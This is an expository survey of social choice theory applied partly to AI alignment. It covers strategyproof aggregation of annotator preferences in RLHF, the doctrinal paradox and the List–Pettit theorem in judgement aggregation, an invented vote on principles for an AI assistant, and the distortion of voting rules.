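A strategyproof method would remove annotators' incentive to misreport their preferences, but it can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. The proof turns an election into a training problem in which annotators value their favourite answer at 1, their second choice at almost 1 and all other answers at almost 0. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method that can choose among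 three or more answers must always pick one particular annotator's favourite. If that annotator's second choice is everyone else's favourite, the method picks an answer worth about 1 in total when another is worth about k. Methods that can choose between only two answers may do even worse, since everyone might value both at almost 0.

The paper extends the bound to randomised methods using Gibbard's later theorem, but that step looks less secure. The theorem requires honesty to be optimal for all utilities consistent with a ranking, whereas the construction assigns only one set of utilities to each ranking.

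### Medians and payments

Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose a method that is not exactly strategyproof. It estimates how much weight each annotator puts on each feature, then takes the median weight for each feature separately, with a cautious allowance for estimation error. As with the tax rates, someone who already wants more of a feature than the median cannot move the median by claiming to want even more. The argument assumes that utilities are weighted sums of known features and that the model can raise or lower each feature independently. The second assumption is strong for text, where adding detail, for instance, usually adds length.

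If the method had the exact reported weights, honesty would be optimal. With n noisy comparisons per annotator and d features, the possible gain from lying is at most proportional to √(d/n), provided the comparisons cover the range of behaviour the model might learn. For k annotators, the paper bounds the welfare loss by a term proportional to √(d/k) plus one proportional to k√(d/n). The loss should therefore approach zero as the number of annotators grows, if the number of comparisons from each grows much faster.

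The first of these terms depends on the median being close to the average, which isn't the case when preferences are lopsided. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators put a weight of −0.1 on a feature and 40 put a weight of 1 on it. The average weight is 0.34, so more of the feature would raise welfare. But the median is −0.1, so the method delivers as little of it as possible, and adding more annotators with the same split of preferences doesn't change this. The method protects against exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, so it also ignores the sincere strong preferences of minorities.

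Charging people for their influence avoids that loss. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers several groups, such as hospitals in one city, that share the cost of a single fine-tuned model. Each group reports its size and a reward model, and the provider maximises total reported value minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without charges, a group that gives every answer some value, but not all the same value, can gain by understating the value of the answer it likes least, whatever the other groups report.

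Sun and colleagues restore the incentive to report honestly by adapting Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, under which each participant pays for the welfare that their report takes from everyone else. In the two-annotator example, an honest first annotator pays nothing, because the second would get answer a anyway. The false report lowers the second annotator's welfare by 1/2, so the first would pay 1/2 and keep only 1/4, which is less than the 1/2 they would get by being honest. The provider can still maximise welfare, but it has to charge participants money. A hospital could reasonably be billed this way, but annotators work for wages and would be unlikely to accept it.

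### Alignment as a choice of impact

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, ask which strategyproof methods exist when utilities are weighted sums of known features. They consider a model that repeatedly chooses between two options. For each choice, they take the model's probability of picking the first option, subtract one half, and multiply the result by the difference between the options' features. The average over all choices is the model's impact, a list of how much more or less of each feature it delivers than a coin toss would. A person's welfare is the sum of the entries in this list, each multiplied by the person's weight for that feature. Any mixture of two achievable impacts is also achievable, at least as a limit, so aligning a model amounts to picking a point in a convex set.

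A method is strategyproof exactly when each person gets their favourite impact from a menu that depends only on other people's reports. A false report cannot change the menu, so it can only lead to a worse choice from it. This condition does not give a way to build such methods, and explicitly listing all of them is still an open problem.

Wojtowicz and colleagues identify a large family of voting rules called voting by issues. People vote for one option in each choice, and an extra vote never makes that option less likely. How strongly they feel has no effect, so they gain nothing by exaggerating. Majority voting on each choice belongs to this family. Gibbard's 1977 theorem does not rule out the family, because people with utilities of this form cannot hold every possible preference over impacts.

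Random dictatorship, the paper's main example, also belongs to the family. One version draws a person at random for each choice, so each option's probability equals the share of people who prefer it. A single model that randomizes its answers can give everyone the same expected welfare as the lottery, exactly or as closely as desired, so a developer does not have to train a separate model for each person.

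In the worst case, random dictatorship achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare. This happens when a few people care intensely about something that almost everyone else weakly opposes. Wojtowicz and colleagues also estimated the welfare loss using real people's choices in four domains. The majority margin below is the gap between the shares of people who favour each option, averaged over choices.

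| Subject of the choices | Welfare lost under random dictatorship | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Language model answers | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The loss is larger where people are more evenly split. These figures depend on utilities inferred from each person's choices. The inference is poor for the trolley problems, where the fitted utilities predicted only 60 percent of the choices held back for testing. The food data come from just 19 people.

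### Does ordinary RLHF reward exaggeration?

Whether annotators can gain by giving strategic feedback in RLHF depends on how consistently they choose. RLHF usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing one answer over another is a logistic function of the difference in their utility. With a difference of 1, an honest annotator picks the better answer about 73 percent of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that annotators gain by choosing as if all their utility differences were larger, and that they gain more the more they exaggerate. If annotators already pick the answer they prefer every time, they cannot exaggerate any further, and RLHF becomes a strategyproof form of voting by issues.

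The result assumes that the training comparisons resemble the choices the model will later face, and that the model answers with the probabilities fitted to the annotators' choices. It doesn't cover a developer who trains the model further until it always gives the higher-scoring answer. "Misreporting" is also an odd word for what these annotators do, since someone who always picks the answer they think better is following the instructions. This counts as exaggeration only because inconsistency is a sign of weak preference in the Bradley–Terry model.

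So far, this work has modelled strategic annotators but not observed any. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove theorems about hypothetical annotators. Sun and colleagues report finding profitable misreports in experiments on language models, but reward models stood in for the groups. Wojtowicz and colleagues used human choices to measure the loss from random dictatorship, not anyone's dishonesty. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of decision rules learned from data, still lists robustness to strategic manipulation as an open problem.

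One annotator among many has little to gain from strategic feedback. The data on language model answers come from 2,387 annotators. If all of them judged the same isolated comparison with equal weight, and one switched from picking an answer 73 percent of the time to always picking it, the model's probability of giving that answer would rise by about 0.01 percentage points. An organised group of 500 doing the same would raise it by more than 5 points.

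## Aggregating judgements on connected questions

Committees often have to answer several questions whose answers constrain one another. A promotions board, for example, decides whether a candidate is qualified, whether they have enough experience and whether to promote them. Judgement aggregation is the part of social choice theory that studies such decisions. Each member submits a set of yes-or-no judgements instead of a ranking, and the aim is to combine these sets into group judgements that are as coherent as each member's own.

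The agenda is the set of logically connected propositions that the group must accept or reject, together with their negations. A person's judgement set contains the propositions on the agenda that they accept. It is complete if it contains either the proposition or its negation for every proposition on the agenda, and consistent if all its members could be true at once. A profile now consists of one judgement set per person, and an aggregation rule turns each profile into a judgement set for the group.

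### Three judges and a contract

The standard example is a court of three judges. The law makes a defendant liable exactly when there was a contract and the defendant breached it. ("Breach" here means doing what the alleged contract forbade, so a judge can accept it while denying that there was a contract.)

| | There was a contract | It was breached | The defendant is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
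| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's answers fit the law. The majority's answers don't, because they accept both premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this kind of case in 1986, although an Italian article by R. Vacca had given a similar example in 1921. List (2009) explains in *The theory of judgment aggregation* that Kornhauser and Sager were interested in a choice between two procedures. The court can vote on the premises and deduce the verdict, which makes the defendant liable, or it can vote on the verdict alone, which does not. The conflict between these outcomes is called the doctrinal paradox. The philosopher Philip Pettit and others later pointed out a more general problem, the discursive dilemma, in which majority voting on connected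 propositions gives a group inconsistent judgements. This can happen even without a legal doctrine or a division into premises and conclusions.

### The List–Pettit theorem

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that the fault is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem covers any agenda that contains two separate propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and the negations of all three. It combines four conditions:

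- Universal domain: the rule must work for every profile of complete and consistent judgement sets.
- Collective rationality: the group's judgement set must always be complete and consistent.
- Anonymity: the result must not change if members exchange judgement sets.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a proposition may depend only on which members accept that proposition, and the same test must apply to every proposition.

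No rule for two or more people meets all four.

The proof uses the judges' profile, in which two judges accept P (contract), two accept Q (breach) and two accept "not both". Anonymity and systematicity together imply that the group's judgement on a proposition can depend only on how many people accept it, so the group must accept all three of these propositions or reject all three. Accepting them all is inconsistent. If the group rejects them all, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q" as well as "not P", which is also inconsistent.

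We can extend the proof to a larger odd number of people by adding them in pairs, with one person accepting both P and Q and the other rejecting both. Each pair adds one vote to each of the three counts, so the counts stay equal. With an even number of people, a similar profile splits the group equally between "P and Q" and its negation, so the group must accept both or neither.

Systematicity is the condition most open to doubt. Its first part, independence, resembles Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives. It forbids a court from using its findings on the contract and the breach to decide liability, a restriction most courts would find odd. The second part requires the same test for every proposition, so a group could not demand more support for "liable" than for "not liable", although many legal systems treat the two differently.

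### Which agendas are safe

With an odd number of voters, majority voting is guaranteed to turn consistent individual judgements into consistent collective ones exactly when no minimally inconsistent set of propositions on the agenda has more than two members. A set is minimally inconsistent if its members cannot all be true, but removing any one of them makes the rest consistent. If the law makes anyone who breaches a contract liable, then "contract", "breach" and "not liable" form such a set. Because it has three members, majority voting can produce inconsistent judgements on an agenda that contains it.

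If every voter is consistent, majorities cannot accept two contradictory propositions, because any two majorities share at least one voter, who would have accepted both. Three majorities, however, need not have a voter in common. Suppose three voters consider a minimally inconsistent set of three propositions, and each rejects a different one and accepts the other two. Each voter is consistent, but every proposition passes by two votes to one.

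In *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, Grandi (2018) expresses the same condition in terms of the constraint that voters' answers must satisfy. Majority voting always respects a constraint that is equivalent to a list of requirements involving at most two questions each, such as "accept the first or reject the second". A budget that covers any two of three projects does not meet this condition, because "reject at least one of the three" cannot be split into requirements on one or two projects. If three voters each approve a different pair, every project wins 2–1 and the group approves more than it can pay for.

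Checking whether a long agenda is safe can be very hard. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2014), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, show that for several classes of rule the problem is typically at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a class believed to be harder than NP. The problem is hard because there are many sets of propositions to consider, and even testing one for consistency may mean searching through every combination of true and false.

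### Arrow's theorem as a special case

A ranking is also a set of judgements. Someone who ranks three alternatives in the order A, B, C accepts "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "A is better than C". If consistency requires preferences to be transitive, then "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A" form a minimally inconsistent set. Condorcet's cycle, in which a majority accepts each of these three judgements, is therefore a discursive dilemma.

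Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, use this translation to derive Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties from a theorem about judgements. That theorem drops anonymity, keeps only the independence part of systematicity, and adds unanimity preservation, which means that if everyone submits the same judgement set, the group adopts it. For agendas with two particular properties, only a dictatorship meets these conditions along with universal domain and collective rationality.

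The first property is that a chain of entailments leads from any proposition on the agenda to any other, where each step may use further propositions as assumptions. With three alternatives, one chain even leads from a proposition to its opposite. "A is better than B" entails "A is better than C" if we assume that B is better than C. This entails "B is better than C" if we assume that B is better than A, and this in turn entails "B is better than A" if we assume that C is better than A. (The assumptions change from step to step, so the chain as a whole is not a valid argument.)

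Because of these chains, a set of voters that can carry one proposition against everyone else can carry every other proposition too. Transitivity plays the same role in Brandt and colleagues' proof of Arrow's theorem.

The second property is that some minimally inconsistent set becomes consistent when an even number of its propositions are negated. For example, reversing the first two preferences in the cycle gives the ranking CBA. This property ensures that a group of voters that can decide the outcome keeps that power when more voters join it. As in the proof of Arrow's theorem, the proof then uses profiles like Condorcet's cycle to narrow the power down to a single voter, the dictator. The theorem's independence condition corresponds to Arrow's, and unanimity preservation corresponds to the Pareto condition.

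The contract agenda lacks the first property, because no chain leads from a negated proposition to an unnegated one. A rule can therefore decide each proposition separately without a dictator. Under one such rule, the court accepts each of "contract", "breach" and "liable" only if all three judges accept it, and otherwise accepts its negation. The result is always consistent, because all the judges accept liability exactly when all of them accept both premises. But any one judge can block a finding of liability, and the rule is not systematic.

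### Reaching a verdict

Four other approaches give the court different results.

| Rule | Contract | Breach | Liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | yes | yes | yes |
| Conclusion-based | no finding | no finding | no |
| Distance-based | tie | tie | tie |
| More than two thirds | no finding | no finding | no finding |

**Premise-based voting** takes a majority vote on each premise and deduces the rest. It is easy to compute, gives the court reasons that support its verdict, and is always consistent if the premises are logically independent of each other. However, it can reach a conclusion that every voter rejects. List and Pettit imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. All three believe they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different premise and accepts the other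 two, so every premise passes 2–1. Premise-based voting then requires them to give up the pay rise, although all three think they should not.

The rule also gives a judge who cares mainly about the verdict a reason to vote dishonestly. Judge 3 thinks the defendant should not be liable but accepts that there was a breach, and can change the verdict to "not liable" by denying the breach. Judge 3 disagrees with the court on two questions either way, the contract and liability after an honest vote, or the contract and the breach after a false one. Endriss and colleagues measure a judge's dissatisfaction by the number of such disagreements, and prove that deciding whether a judge can gain by voting dishonestly is NP-complete in general. As with voting rules, this is a worst-case result, and it does not make manipulation hard in a case with two premises.

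List reports a general result that a rule is immune to this kind of manipulation exactly when it satisfies independence and never switches from accepting a proposition to rejecting it because more people support it. Giving up independence makes the premise-based and distance-based rules possible, but it also makes them vulnerable to strategic voting.

**Conclusion-based voting** lets the court decide whether the defendant is liable without saying why. Nobody can manipulate a yes-or-no majority vote, but a later court would not know whether the claim failed for lack of a contract or for lack of a breach. That is a serious drawback for a court, which has to justify its decisions and treat similar cases alike.

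Each of these two procedures is better at avoiding one kind of mistake. Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, assume that each judge has the same chance, above one half, of being right about each premise, and that all these judgements are independent. With three judges who are each right about a premise 80 percent of the time, premise-based voting misses a liable defendant in 20 percent of cases, compared with 30 percent for conclusion-based voting. When only one premise is true, premise-based voting wrongly finds the defendant liable in 9 percent of cases, compared with 7 percent. Alabert and Farré prove that premise-based voting is always better in their model if both kinds of error matter equally. In a criminal trial, a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful acquittal, so conclusion-based voting may be the safer choice. Judges who hear the same evidence also tend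 to make the same mistakes, so their judgements are not independent as the model assumes.

**Distance-based rules** look for a compromise. The Hamming distance between two judgement sets is the number of questions on which they differ. The rule picks the consistent and complete set with the smallest total distance to the members' own sets. For the court, there are four to consider:

| Contract, breach, liable | Distance to Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Total |
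|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| yes, no, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| no, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| no, no, no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The judges' own judgement sets tie for first place, so the verdict depends on how the court breaks the tie. When the propositions compare alternatives in pairs, this rule is the Kemeny rule. Endriss and colleagues prove that computing the rule's outcome is complete for parallel access to NP, as is the Kemeny winner problem. A case with thirty independent premises has more than a billion consistent judgement sets.

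Another weakness is that the result depends on how the organisers write the agenda. Suppose they add "the defendant owes damages", which gives the court no new information because all the judges consider it equivalent to "the defendant is liable". The total for full liability rises from 4 to 6, while the totals for Judge 2's and Judge 3's sets rise only to 5. The defendant is then no longer liable under any tie-break.

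**Supermajority rules** accept a proposition only if the share of voters who accept it reaches a set threshold above one half. If the largest minimally inconsistent set has k members, any threshold above (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency, because k majorities of that size must share at least one voter. In the contract case k is 3, so the threshold must be above two thirds, which requires unanimity on a court of three. The judges are not unanimous on any proposition, so the rule accepts none.

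With more people, the rule can accept propositions without accepting what follows from them. Suppose 70 of 100 jurors accept the contract, 70 accept the breach and 40 accept both. The jury then finds both a contract and a breach, but makes no finding on liability. If it also accepted whatever its findings imply, it would hold the defendant liable with the support of only 40 jurors.

The conflict also disappears in a case List and Pettit describe, where the members can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of people, the majority then agrees with the person in the middle on everything, so its judgements are consistent. The three judges cannot stand in such a line, because each is alone on one of the three questions, so all three would have to be at an end. Discussion might bring a group closer to this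 pattern, but a court cannot rely on that happening.

Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no judgements avoids the theorem. The average of several people's coherent probabilities is always coherent, and averaging treats all people equally and all propositions equally. If each judge is certain of their own answers, the court's average probabilities are 2/3 for the contract, 2/3 for the breach and 1/3 for liability, which are coherent. But a court has to give a verdict, and if it accepts every proposition whose average probability is above one half, the original inconsistency returns.

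### How likely the paradox is

If judges decided every premise by tossing a coin, the paradox would occur about 9 percent of the time in a court of three and almost 25 percent of the time in a very large court with an odd number of judges. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (Liu and Xia, 2021) uses a more general model, in which each person has their own probability for every combination of answers to the premises. An imaginary adversary chooses these probabilities from a permitted range to make the paradox as likely as possible, and each person's answers are then drawn independently. The model therefore allows any relationship between people's underlying views but assumes that the noise in their answers is independent.

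When any number of premises determine one conclusion and the thresholds for acceptance are fixed, the worst-case chance of a paradox among n people is zero, shrinks exponentially as n grows, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, or does not shrink towards zero. The theorem assumes that every combination of answers has at least some small fixed probability. The 1/√n case occurs only when the conclusion repeats or negates a single premise, where a paradox can arise only from a tied vote. If the conclusion depends on two or more premises, a large group therefore has either almost no risk of a paradox or a risk that adding more people does not remove.

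The risk that a large group accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion depends on the average of people's probabilities. In one of Liu and Xia's examples, average support can be 64 percent for each of two premises but only 32 percent for both together. A large group will then almost always accept the premises and reject the conclusion. In another example, at least 64 percent accept both premises, and the risk shrinks exponentially as the group grows. The risk is greatest when both premises are fairly popular, but with different people.

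The paradox can arise even when the judges are able. Alabert and Farré report an earlier result of List's for judges who judge independently and are equally likely to be right about each of two premises. If the defendant is liable and the judges are right about each premise less than about 71 percent of the time (the square root of one half), the paradox becomes almost certain as the court grows. For example, a judge who is right about each premise 70 percent of the time is right about both only 49 percent of the time, so in a large court, majorities will almost certainly accept both premises correctly but wrongly reject liability.

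Liu and Xia confirmed their theorem with simulated votes. They note that real data is scarce because many of these decisions are rare and confidential. Researchers therefore still don't know how often real groups encounter the paradox.

### Voting on principles for an AI system

People who write principles for an AI system face a similar problem if they put each principle to a separate vote, as the organisers of some public exercises have done. The following example is invented. A company asks 100 people about three principles for an assistant that other businesses will use in their products:

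- It never refuses or dodges a direct question.
- It never says anything false.
- It keeps a business's instructions secret if the business asks it to.

Any two of these principles are compatible, but all three conflict when a user asks directly what the instructions are, because the assistant must then refuse, lie or reveal the secret. Suppose everyone sees this and each person rejects one principle.

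| | Never dodges a question | Never says anything false | Keeps instructions secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 people | yes | yes | no |
| 45 people | no | yes | yes |
| 25 people | yes | no | yes |
| Total in favour | 55 | 75 | 70 |

All three principles win a majority, but no assistant can follow all three. If the company votes on them one at a time and drops any that conflicts with those already accepted, the last one loses. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose which principle is dropped, and could get an assistant that is allowed to lie, though 75 of the 100 people oppose that.

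The distance-based rule drops the ban on dodging questions because this overrules the smallest majority. The total distance is 110, compared with 140 for giving up secrecy and 150 for allowing falsehoods. A two-thirds threshold accepts the other two principles and leaves the ban undecided, even though accepting those two implies that the assistant must sometimes dodge a question. Both results seem reasonable here, but they would be harder to defend if the 55 people cared much more about direct answers than the others cared about secrecy. The ballots do not record how much people cared.

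Drafters cannot avoid the problem by comparing every pair of principles for conflicts. Majority voting can handle conflicts between two principles, as long as each voter is consistent, because two incompatible principles cannot both win a majority. The problem arises when three or more principles conflict only as a group, which comparing pairs does not reveal.

Real principles are often less strict than these. "Prefer honest answers" and "respect confidentiality" do not contradict each other, because each allows exceptions. The result of the vote is then formally consistent, but it doesn't determine which principle should take priority in a particular case, so the developers or the trained model will settle that without the voters. Real voters are also less consistent, and some would accept all three of the strict principles above because they did not think of the awkward question or because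 the survey never asked them to choose. If enough people accept incompatible principles, even two that directly contradict each other can both pass.

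## Distortion when utilities are unrestricted

Yes-or-no judgements and rankings don't show how strongly people feel. Distortion measures how much welfare a group can lose because its voting rule lacks this information. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the concept in 2006 for software agents, which may know their utilities exactly but can communicate less by voting. Caragiannis and Procaccia (2010), in *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication*, give the example of rovers on Mars choosing among a million plans. A rover that scored every plan on a scale of one to a million would send about 20 million bits, but it can name its favourite plan in 20 bits.

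Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues argue in *Optimal Social Choice Functions* that most people find it much easier to compare alternatives than to put a number on each. Implicit utilitarian voting therefore aims to get as much welfare as possible from rankings alone.

### The definition

Each voter has a utility of at least zero for every alternative, and sw(x) stands for the welfare of an alternative x. The rule receives only the rankings. Utilities are consistent with a ranking if the voter never places one alternative above another that they value more, though they may value the two equally. A rule's distortion on a profile is the largest possible value, over all utilities consistent with the profile, of

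(the highest sw(x) of any alternative x) ÷ sw(the winner).

For a randomised rule, the expected welfare of the lottery replaces the welfare of the winner. The distortion of a rule is its largest distortion on any profile with m alternatives and any number of voters.

The first quantity is the welfare that someone who could see the utilities would achieve. Consistency is the only link between ballots and utilities, so it determines how much information about the utilities can be inferred from a vote. The definition takes the worst case, so a rule with a distortion of 2 achieves at least half the best possible welfare whatever the voters' utilities are, and nobody has to estimate which utilities are likely. The definition also uses a ratio, so the unit of utility doesn't matter as long as it is the same for every voter.

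### Why utilities need a common scale

Rankings do not show whether voters' utilities share a common scale, because multiplying one voter's utilities by a million leaves that voter's ranking unchanged. *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) concludes that some normalisation is essential. Without it, every deterministic rule has unbounded distortion. For example, if two voters disagree about a and b and the rule elects a, the voter who prefers b may care a million times more.

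Randomising helps only a little. Suppose each of m alternatives is some voter's favourite. Any lottery gives at least one of them a probability of 1/m or less. If one of that alternative's supporters cares enormously about it and nobody else cares about anything, the lottery achieves at most about 1/m of the best possible welfare. A lottery that ignores the ballots and gives every alternative a probability of 1/m always achieves at least 1/m of the best possible welfare, because it elects the best alternative with that probability. No rule that uses the ballots can therefore have a better worst-case guarantee than this lottery.

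Most of the literature therefore assumes that each voter's utilities add up to 1 (the unit-sum assumption) but otherwise leaves them unrestricted. A voter who cares only about their favourite values it at 1 and everything else at 0, while a completely indifferent voter values each of the m alternatives at 1/m.

Suppose again that there are two voters, one who prefers a to b and one who prefers b to a. If the rule elects a, the worst case is that the first voter values both at 1/2 and the second values only b. Then b is worth 3/2 in total and a is worth 1/2, so the distortion is 3. By symmetry, electing b has the same distortion. A coin flip does better. The two voters' utilities add up to 2, so the expected welfare of a coin flip is always 1. Neither alternative can be worth more than 3/2, so the distortion is 1.5.

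### Borda against plurality

The Borda rule has unlimited distortion even with the unit-sum assumption. Suppose one voter ranks four alternatives a, w, c, b and another ranks them b, w, c, a. Borda gives w 4 points, a and b 3 each, and c 2, so w wins. If each voter cares only about their favourite, w has a total utility of 0, while a and b have 1 each.

Rules that always elect the Condorcet winner fail in the same way. If three voters have different favourites and all rank w second, w beats each favourite by 2 to 1 but may give no voter any utility. Copeland's rule, the Kemeny rule, Dodgson's rule and maximal lotteries therefore all have unlimited distortion.

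Plurality's distortion is at most m². Its winner is the favourite of at least n/m voters, and each of them values it at 1/m or more, since a voter's favourite cannot be worth less to them than the average alternative. The winner's welfare is therefore at least n/m², and no alternative's welfare can exceed n.

The m² growth is real, and no deterministic rule can avoid it. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, describe a profile that shows why. With 12 alternatives and 100 voters, it looks like this:

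- Ten of the alternatives are each the favourite of ten voters.
- The other two, x and y, are nobody's favourite. The supporters of five of the ten favourites rank x second, and the supporters of the other five rank y second.

If the rule elects x or y, the winner may be worth nothing, because every voter may value only their favourite. Otherwise it elects one of the ten favourites, as plurality does. Call the winner a, and suppose its ten supporters rank x second. In the worst case, these supporters value all 12 alternatives equally, so a is worth only 10/12 in total. The 50 voters who rank y second value y and their favourite at 1/2 each, and everyone else values only their favourite. Then y is worth 25 to those 50 voters and 10/12 to a's supporters, so its total value is 31 times that of a.

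For m alternatives, the same construction gives m(m − 2)/4 + 1, so the lowest possible distortion of a deterministic rule grows in proportion to m². Plurality's distortion is within a constant factor of this minimum.

### What randomisation can achieve

Boutilier and colleagues proved that the distortion of randomised rules must grow at least in proportion to √m. Suppose there are 100 alternatives and 100 voters, and ten of the alternatives get ten first-place votes each. Any lottery must give at least one of these ten, call it x, a probability of at most 1/10. If x's supporters care only about x and the other 90 voters are indifferent, x has a welfare of 10.9 and every other alternative has a welfare of 0.9. The lottery's expected welfare is then at most 1.9, so its distortion is at least 5.7.

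They also proposed a simple rule that comes close to this limit. Each voter gives 1/k points to the alternative they rank in place k. The rule then tosses a coin to decide whether to pick an alternative uniformly at random or with probability proportional to its points. An alternative in place k cannot be worth more than 1/k to the voter, who values the k − 1 alternatives above it at least as much, so an alternative's total points are an upper limit on its welfare. The rule picks an alternative with a high total fairly often, and one with a low total cannot be much better than a random choice.

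This harmonic rule has a distortion of order √(m log m) and is strategyproof. Its second part is equivalent to drawing a random voter, then drawing a place in that voter's ranking, with higher places more likely, and electing the alternative in that place. Voters therefore do best by ranking honestly. Umang Bhaskar and others proved that no strategyproof rule has a distortion of lower order under the unit-sum assumption.

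*Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) closed the remaining gap, up to a constant factor, with the stable lottery rule. The rule's distortion is at most 2√m, and no rule can guarantee less than √m/2. It is designed to avoid neglecting any large group of voters, because such a group may care intensely about its favourites while everyone else is indifferent.

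The rule first considers committees of √m alternatives, so ten when there are 100. For a given committee and any alternative x, count the voters who prefer x to every member. A stable lottery is a lottery over committees for which this count averages less than n/√m for every x. Sometimes no single committee achieves this, but a lottery always can. The proof uses a zero-sum game, as with maximal lotteries. One player picks a committee of k alternatives, and the other picks x to maximise the number of voters who prefer it to every member. By the minimax theorem, it is enough to show that the first player has a good reply to any lottery over x. That player can draw k alternatives from the same lottery. For each voter, x is then one of k + 1 draws from that lottery, so the chance that the voter strictly prefers it to all the others is at most 1/(k + 1).

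The stable lottery rule tosses a coin. On heads it draws a committee from the stable lottery and elects a random member, and on tails it elects a random alternative out of all m. The guarantee follows in four steps:

1. Compare a committee with any alternative x. If a voter does not prefer x to the whole committee, some member is worth at least as much to them as x. For any other voter, x is worth at most 1.
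2. The members' combined welfare is therefore, on average, at least sw(x) − n/√m. A random member gets 1/√m of this, which is sw(x)/√m − n/m.
3. A random alternative out of all m has an expected welfare of n/m, because all the utilities add up to n.
4. The coin averages these two amounts, and the terms in n/m cancel. The expected welfare is at least sw(x)/(2√m).

With 100 alternatives, this guarantee is a distortion of at most 20, compared with at least 2,451 for any deterministic rule. But that ensures only 5 percent of the best possible welfare, and the rule sometimes elects an alternative that everyone ranks last. Ebadian and colleagues note that shifting such an alternative's probability to another that everyone prefers does not raise the distortion. The guarantee is also weak when there are very many alternatives. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) applies stable lotteries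 to utilities that are weighted sums of d features, and obtains a distortion of order √d regardless of the number of alternatives.

### The best lottery for one election

These bounds describe worst-case profiles, so Boutilier and colleagues also study a rule that picks, for each profile, the lottery with the lowest distortion. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) calls this the instance-optimal rule. Solving a linear programme gives the lottery in polynomial time, with extra constraints replacing the search for the worst utilities.

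In an example from Ebadian and colleagues, three voters rank ABC, BAC and ACB. Everyone prefers A to C, so the lottery gives C no probability. If it gives A too much, the worst case is that the second voter cares only about B and the others are indifferent, so B has a total utility of 5/3 and A has 2/3. If it gives B too much, the worst case is that the first and third voters care only about A and the second is indifferent, so A has 7/3 and B has 1/3. The distortion is the same in both cases when A's probability is 10/17 (about 59 percent), and it is then 17/11 (about 1.55). Electing A with certainty would give a distortion of 2.5.

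The same calculation for the earlier election with four ABC, three CBA and two BCA voters gives an awkward result.

| Choice | Distortion on this profile |
|---|---|
| A | 4 |
| B | 7 |
| C | 5 |
| A, B or C with equal probability | 1.89 |
| Best lottery (36% A, 33% B, 31% C) | 1.83 |

A has the lowest distortion of the three alternatives even though it is the Condorcet loser, and B has the highest even though it is the Borda and Condorcet winner. In B's worst case, the ABC voters care only about A, the CBA voters care only about C, and B's two supporters are indifferent among all three, so A's total utility is 4⅔ and B's is ⅔. The best lottery has only slightly lower distortion than choosing without looking at the ballots.

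### Does distortion favour the wrong rules?

Few voting theorists would accept that plurality is a better rule than Borda, so plurality's lower distortion is at least as much a reason to doubt the measure as to doubt Borda. Part of the problem is that distortion is a ratio, so it becomes enormous whenever the winner is worth almost nothing, even if no alternative is worth much. Some researchers instead use regret, the largest possible difference between the best alternative's welfare and the winner's. In the two-voter Borda example, electing w has infinite distortion and electing a has a distortion of 5, but both have a regret of 1. In the nine-voter election, all three alternatives have a regret of 4. Plurality and Borda therefore do equally well on regret in these examples.

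Under some assumptions, the Borda rule gives the highest expected welfare. Boutilier and colleagues suppose that each voter's utilities are drawn independently from one distribution that treats all alternatives alike. The rule with the highest expected welfare then scores each place on a ballot by the expected utility of the alternative ranked there. If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the scores for three alternatives are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. These are equally spaced, so the rule is equivalent to Borda. In the nine-voter election, B's expected welfare is 5, against 4.25 for both A and C.

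But the best points depend heavily on the choice of distribution. If people usually care far more about their favourite than about anything else, the best points are close to plurality's. The model also makes every ranking equally likely for each voter, which Boutilier and colleagues consider unrealistic. They suggest learning the points from a sample of real utilities instead. In their tests on one simulated population and one real data set, the learned rules and Borda both lost very little welfare on average.

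### How rare is the worst case?

The worst cases above arise only when the winner's supporters are all nearly indifferent and its opponents care intensely, which is an unlikely coincidence. Someone who knows the voters well may reasonably ignore this possibility. The argument for distortion is that the designer of a rule often doesn't know the voters, and a worst-case guarantee holds whatever their utilities are.

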